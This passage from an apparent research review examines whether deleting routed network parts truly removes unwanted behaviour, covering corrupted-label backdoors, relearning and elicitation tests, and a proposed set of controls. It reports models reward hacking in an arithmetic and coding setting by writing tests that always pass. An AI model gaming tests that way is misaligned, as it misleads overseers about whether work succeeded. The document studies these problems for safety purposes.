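| Full REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Retraining did poorly because the network learned the corruption again from the corrupted images that had not been found. REM did best, but little of its gain came from the new neurons. In the fourth row, the researchers repaired the network by fine-tuning it on the data without the known corrupted images, while still pushing the original part away from the known wrong labels. These two steps account for 42 of the 46 percentage points that REM gained over no unlearning. Schoepf and colleagues describe redirection as essential, and it may well be in the hardest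 cases, such as a visual trigger with few known examples, but on average it added only about four points.

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that the corruption moved. The visual trigger and half of the corrupted images were known. At first, the original part gave the wrong label associated with the trigger to 99% of the corrupted images. Over five passes through the data, this fell to about 10%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The network still gave that label when the channel was active.

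### The same neurons with different steering

Example-tied dropout, an earlier method related to memorization sinks, is the most useful comparison for spare capacity. It reserves part of the network from the start and gives every image its own random set of reserved neurons, whether or not the image is known to be corrupted. After training, the researchers delete the reserved part. In the comparison with REM, the reserved part was as large as the part they kept.

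Deleting the reserved neurons raised the share of corrupted images given their true label to 57.0%, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary network of the same final size. Size matters here because an ordinary network twice as wide memorised more of the corruption and scored only 15.2%. Deletion helped only with the less regular kinds of corruption. It made almost no difference when the wrong label was tied to a visual trigger, because the same rule applied to many images and the shared neurons could learn it like any other concept.

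Schoepf and colleagues then trained a network with the same kind of reserved part, but assigned all the corrupted images to the same reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons now removed the visual trigger too. Only the assignment of images to neurons had changed, not the amount of spare capacity. This version requires knowing every corrupted image in advance, so it is a demonstration and not a practical method. The result suggests that untargeted spare capacity can absorb exceptions but not rules. Reward hacking is much more like a rule, since the same trick earns reward on many tasks.

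None of these runs isolates the effect of the neurons that REM adds after training. A run that did would give every image, including the known corrupted ones, a random set of new neurons in the third step and keep everything else the same. If the result matched full REM, the common channel would be unnecessary.

Cloud and colleagues ran this kind of control for their own procedure on the forest stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, about 1% of the model's parameters, and trained the model with every neuron running and learning on every story. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model, exactly as in the routed run. The deletion had a negligible effect on the loss, so a small removable part that was merely present and trainable had absorbed almost nothing that the model needed. This is a purer test of spare capacity than the modules of Roland and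 colleagues, because the labels did not determine when the added neurons ran.

In the routed run, Cloud and colleagues also gave the original neurons a negative learning rate, −0.75 times the normal one, on the words most specific to forest stories, which trained them to predict those words less well. They worried that the new neurons might have masked this damage and that deleting them exposed it. Preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. After deletion, the routed model was better than a model that had never seen forest stories at predicting the words they had routed, but worse at predicting the other words in forest stories. If the negative learning rate were responsible for the model's poor performance on forest stories, the routed words should have suffered most.

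## Tests that separate removal from concealment and damage

A behaviour can disappear after a deletion for at least three reasons. The first is true removal, where the behaviour depended on something that only the removable part contained. The second is concealment, where the kept part could still produce the behaviour but nothing triggers it any more. In the arithmetic game, for example, the kept adapter might retain the ability to write a test that always passes, while the removable adapter supplied the tendency to write one. The third is damage to the model, which Cloud and colleagues worried about. The game requires answers in a fixed file format, and a model that can no longer produce that format can neither cheat nor solve the problem.

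All three lead to the same low rate of cheating, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

### Relearning after deletion

Relearning speed is a test for concealment. If a model relearns the removed subject faster than a model that never learned it can learn it, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned every parameter on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps for the model with its biology part deleted, 350 for the model trained without articles on biology or related subjects, and 325 for the model whose training left out only the biology articles. The model trained on everything recovered in 50 steps after they applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text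 in a random direction.

Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology, so 350 steps contained about 92 million, compared with only about 137 million in the whole dataset. The filtered models were more or less learning biology from scratch, and the model with the deleted part needed as much text as they did.

But this model had learned little biology even before the deletion, so the test is mostly evidence that masking kept biology out of the remaining parameters, and weaker evidence about the deletion. A relearning test on the looser variant, which had learned much more biology before deletion, would be more informative, but Shilov and colleagues do not report one.

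In their experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues used much less training, with 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. GRAM and the filtered model each gained 0.09 in compute ratio on those topics, as expected if GRAM's core had no hidden knowledge of them.

The filtered model had nothing to recover, so its gain measures how much a model learns from the test. The model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, gained 0.14. Roughly two thirds of that apparent recovery might have been new learning, although gains from different starting levels are not strictly comparable. Without the filtered model for comparison, the whole gain would have looked like hidden knowledge.

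The amount of relearning data also affects comparisons between models. In their experiments on virology and other restricted subjects, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was about 22% of what the smallest model had seen of each subject in training, but only 0.2% for the largest. Larger models resisted relearning more, which they note is to be expected when the relative amount of data shrinks. They also expect that an adversary with much more data could partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

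### Checks for damage

A badly damaged model can pass a relearning test. DEMix, which has one expert per subject, scored 0.30 on removed topics after relearning, by far the lowest of any method, but it had hardly learned to write stories.

Shilov and colleagues used three checks for damage. One is logit calibration, which trains one extra number per vocabulary item after deletion. The training minimised the loss on the unwanted text plus 100 times the loss on the wanted text, so it could not improve performance on the unwanted text by making the other much worse. Calibration can make the word "enzyme" more likely in general, but it can't teach the model which contexts the word belongs in. Any loss that remains on the unwanted text is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than the loss before calibration. They calibrated the filtered models in the same way.

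They also looked at the loss on individual tokens. An average loss of 3 could mean that every token has a loss of 3, or nine tenths have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 21. The second pattern would suggest that deletion had broken a few predictions and left most of the knowledge intact. In the Wikipedia model, the losses on biology rose moderately across many tokens, with no large group of extreme values.

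Roland and colleagues made a similar comparison on a few example sentences. With the virology module deleted, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed on grammatical words. General damage would have affected both. However, MaxEnt produced the same pattern, even though the knowledge came back easily. Losses on individual tokens can therefore help rule out damage, but they do not distinguish removal from concealment.

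The third check used undertrained models. After the deletion, the Wikipedia model was slightly worse than the filtered models at general subjects, and a weaker model might also relearn biology more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the relearning test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, at 8,000 and 8,500 of about 9,700 steps, whose loss on general subjects matched that of the Wikipedia model. The Wikipedia model relearned biology about as slowly as the undertrained model whose filter had removed only biology, so general weakness does not explain its resistance.

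This comparison also showed a slight sign of concealment, because the biology loss of the model with the deleted part at first fell faster than the undertrained model's. The two curves met later. Shilov and colleagues conclude that deletion may have removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

### How relearning and elicitation tests can mislead

The main difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions as well as reveal knowledge it still has. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before these authors were invented and so had no knowledge of them to recover. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions still made it significantly better at the others, which they attribute to spurious correlations in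 the questions. Keeping the training and test questions separate is therefore sensible but not enough. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) takes this precaution by retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and testing on the rest.

Fine-tuning on very few examples gives clearer evidence. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on just five examples of material the model was meant to keep brought accuracy back to 62.4%. Those examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to well over a thousand questions, so RMU had probably concealed the knowledge rather than removed it.

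The training data used in a recovery test can also decide its result. Feng and colleagues found that a model usually recovered from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. *BLUR* (2025) reports more recovery when the two datasets overlap more, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar syntax as a hidden cause of recovery. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that models' vulnerability to further training on the removed subject differed substantially from their vulnerability to fine-tuning on something else. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the choice of recovery test can change how unlearning methods compare.

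A reference model helps with most of these problems because it receives the same amount of the same data. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with generators retrained without the unwanted images. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits and more on faces, so a result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that there is no true oracle for what a large language model knows, because retraining one from scratch is usually too expensive. They propose a measure that needs no further training. It takes a model's activations on a question about, say, Harry Potter and subtracts its activations on the same question without the identifying names. Across many questions, these differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, but scatter if the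 subject is an invented person. The measure separated known from unknown subjects in all ten models they tested. After unlearning, more scatter was associated with less recovery when the prompt contained helpful examples (a rank correlation of −0.51), but the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack. The measure can therefore supplement a relearning test but not replace it.

When adapters are trained on a frozen model, researchers don't need to train a separate reference model for relearning. The base model preserves exactly what the model knew before the adapters were added, so researchers can attach fresh adapters to it and use that as the reference. In the arithmetic game, they could continue training the deployed model and this reference without a monitor and count the steps until each cheats on 38% of attempts. They would need to account for the deployed model's better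 arithmetic, which reduces the benefit of cheating.

Elicitation tests have a similar weakness, because a prompt can also carry information. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that optimises a string of 100 tokens to bring back forgotten answers. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough to specify 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions (about 1,430 bits). To test this in practice, they optimised a string on a model that they had deliberately overtrained on the test questions. Adding the string to the original model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Giving an untrained model the same prompt, as Ward and colleagues did with prompts that asked for cheating, shows how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

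Passing an elicitation test is weaker evidence of removal than passing a relearning test. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored forgotten knowledge in a six-billion-parameter model, although adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and lower numerical precision did not.

### A full set of controls

A convincing experiment on removable parts would include eight controls. The table gives, for each, a result that would count against a particular explanation.

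| Control | Possible result | Explanation it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement before deletion | The full model already lacks the behaviour | Deletion removed it |
| Unrouted twin | Deletion leaves much more of the behaviour than in the routed model | The capacity account |
| Deletion of the other part | The behaviour falls just as much | The routing account |
| Deletion of a random part of equal size | The behaviour falls much less than when the removable part goes | The spreading account |
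| Shuffled labels | The behaviour falls as much as with real labels | The routing account |
| Earlier checkpoint with the same wanted skill | It shows the unwanted behaviour just as rarely | Deletion is more selective than stopping early |
| Elicitation test | The behaviour returns above the base model's rate under the same prompt | True removal |
| Relearning test | The behaviour returns faster than in a model that never learned it | True removal |

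The unrouted twin needs the same learning rate and anchor updates as the routed model. If the anchor updates use the monitor to penalise cheating, as in the six small environments, the twin should keep those penalties. Otherwise the comparison will reflect the effects of the penalties as well as the masks. Researchers should also measure the twin before deletion, because a low cheating rate afterwards could mean that it never learned to cheat.

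Deleting the kept adapter instead of the removable one tests whether the removable adapter is enough to produce the behaviour. If a routed model cheats often with only its removable adapter switched on and rarely with only its kept adapter on, the cheating is in the removable adapter, as the routing account predicts. If it cheats at about the same intermediate rate in both cases, the two adapters share the behaviour. If it cheats in neither case, the behaviour needs both adapters, and deleting either one would have hidden it.

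Deleting random neurons is a more informative comparison when the removable part is a small share of the total. The two adapters on Qwen3-8B have 64 neurons each in every block. A random 64 of those 128 would include about 32 from the removable adapter, so even a perfectly localized behaviour would weaken considerably. In the Wikipedia model, the removable part has 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block. A random 64 would include only one of them on average, so the contrast with deleting the removable part is much sharper.

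Shuffling the labels keeps the number of masked updates the same but makes the choice of which updates to mask unrelated to the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues came close to this test when they varied both kinds of labelling error in the bilingual model. When the same share of Spanish and English text is labelled as Spanish, the labels contain no information about the language. However, they report only how the routed model compared with filtering at each setting, and the English text for the anchor updates was always correctly labelled.

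Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint shows whether stopping training sooner would have worked as well as deletion. Compute ratios already include this comparison, because an ordinary model after 94% of its training scores 0.94 on every subject by definition. GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.77 on removed topics, a gap that stopping early could not have produced. The comparison matters more in reinforcement learning, because a model may learn the honest skill before it learns to cheat.

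### Measuring selectivity

Several of these controls become easier to compare with a measure of how selective a deletion was. Let ℓ be the log-odds of a behaviour. The share of the training shift that a deletion removed is

share removed = (ℓ<sub>full</sub> − ℓ<sub>deployed</sub>) / (ℓ<sub>full</sub> − ℓ<sub>base</sub>)

where "full" is the trained model before deletion, "deployed" is the model after deletion and "base" is the base model. The calculation is done once for the unwanted behaviour and once for the wanted skill, and selectivity is the first share minus the second. An ideal deletion removes 100% of the unwanted shift and 0% of the wanted one, which gives a selectivity of 100 points. Deleting the only trained adapter from a frozen model removes 100% of both, for a selectivity of zero. On the spreading account, the two shares are similar and selectivity is again close to zero.

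The published rates of cheating in the arithmetic game are 4.7% for the base model, up to 38% before deletion and 1.6% after it. In log-odds, these are −3.01, −0.49 and −4.12. Training raised the log-odds by 2.52 and deletion lowered them by 3.63, so deletion removed about 144% of the shift. The table applies the same calculation to Ward and colleagues' other figures.

| | Base model | Before deletion | After deletion | Share removed |
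|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game, cheating | 4.7% | Up to 38% | 1.6% | 144% |
| Arithmetic game, honest skill | 60.2% | Not stated | 79.2% | Unknown |
| HumanEval, cheating | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% | 108% |
| HumanEval, honest skill | 60.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | −31% |
| LeetCode, cheating | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% | 110% |
| LeetCode, honest skill | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.3% | Not meaningful |

The 144% is less precise than it looks. The 38% counts only replaced tests, whereas the other two rates count every kind of cheating. Adding the other kinds at their base rates would only lower the result to 142%. But "up to 38%" is a maximum, and if the average before deletion were 20%, the result would be 168%. A share above 100% means that the deployed model cheats less than the base model. The excess over 100% grows as the shift from training shrinks, so a higher share does not indicate more thorough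 removal.

Ward and colleagues plot the full model's success rate on honest arithmetic, the wanted skill, over the course of training but do not state it. If it was 90%, deletion removed 48% of the gain in honest skill, and if it was 95%, deletion removed 64%. As long as training improved the full model's honest arithmetic at all, the share of the gain removed must be below 100%, because the deployed model is still better than the base model. The deletion was therefore selective to some degree. Taking the 144% at face value, its selectivity would be about 96 points if the full model scored 90% and about 80 points if it scored 95%, and it could not be below about 44 points.

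The full-model figures for cheating and honest skill are both missing for the unrouted control, so its selectivity in the arithmetic game is unknown. The most useful number, the difference in selectivity between the routed model and the control, is therefore also unknown.

HumanEval is the only one of the three tasks with complete figures and a clear gain in the wanted skill. On it, deletion removed all of the added cheating and none of the added skill. The −31% means the model became slightly better at the task after deletion, but this is within the noise. If the full model's score were one standard error higher, the share of added skill removed would be about +9%. On LeetCode, the full model was no better at honest work than the base model, so deletion had no gain to remove, and dividing by a shift close to zero gives a meaningless number.

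The same calculation works for compute ratios if you take their logarithms and use the filtered model as the baseline. In the stories experiment, GRAM scored 0.95 on a topic with its module in place and 0.77 without it, compared with 0.78 for the filtered model. Deleting the module removed about 109% of what training on the topic had added. It barely changed the core's score on general stories, which was about 0.93 with or without a module.

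### Which studies ran which controls

None of the main experiments included all eight controls. The table covers two experiments by Ward and colleagues, one by Shilov and colleagues, and one by Roland and colleagues.

| Control | Ward and colleagues, arithmetic game | Ward and colleagues, coding transcripts | Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | Roland and colleagues, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
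| Measurement before deletion | Cheating stated, skill only plotted | Roughly, for the unrouted twin | Yes | Yes |
| Unrouted twin | Yes, but anchor updates not specified | Yes, without separate anchor updates | None reported | Partly, as labels still chose the active module |
| Deletion of the other part | Yes | For the unrouted twin | None reported | None reported |
| Deletion of a random part | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
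| Shuffled labels | None reported | None reported | Only varied error rates, in the bilingual model | None reported |
| Earlier checkpoint | None reported | None reported | Yes | Built into the compute ratio |
| Elicitation test | None reported | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Relearning test | None reported | None reported | Yes | Yes |

In the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues deleted the other part by running the model with only the removable adapter switched on. They conclude that this adapter held all of the cheating by the end of training, though they show the result only as a curve.

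No single experiment shows both that the labels mattered and that the removed learning was really gone. Ward and colleagues, who studied behaviour, have the best unrouted twins but did not test relearning. Shilov and Roland and their colleagues, who studied knowledge, have relearning tests and filtered reference models, but no twin that ignores the labels completely.

Other studies ran some of the missing checks. Cloud and colleagues trained a full twin model without routing on the forest stories. Ghosal and colleagues partly shuffled the identifiers that determine which sinks run with a text, and the placebo directions in the post on steering vectors served a similar purpose for routing. Riché and colleagues tested their models with prompts that asked for the unwanted trait. But these results come from different methods and models, so they can't be combined into one complete set.

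Many of the missing controls would take little compute. If the researchers saved their checkpoints, they could measure the full model, delete the other part or a random part, test an earlier checkpoint and try an eliciting prompt without any new training. A relearning test would need only a short training run. Only the unrouted twin and the shuffled labels require repeating the full training, and Ward and colleagues have already trained the twin. Evaluating that twin before deletion would supply both figures missing for the arithmetic game.
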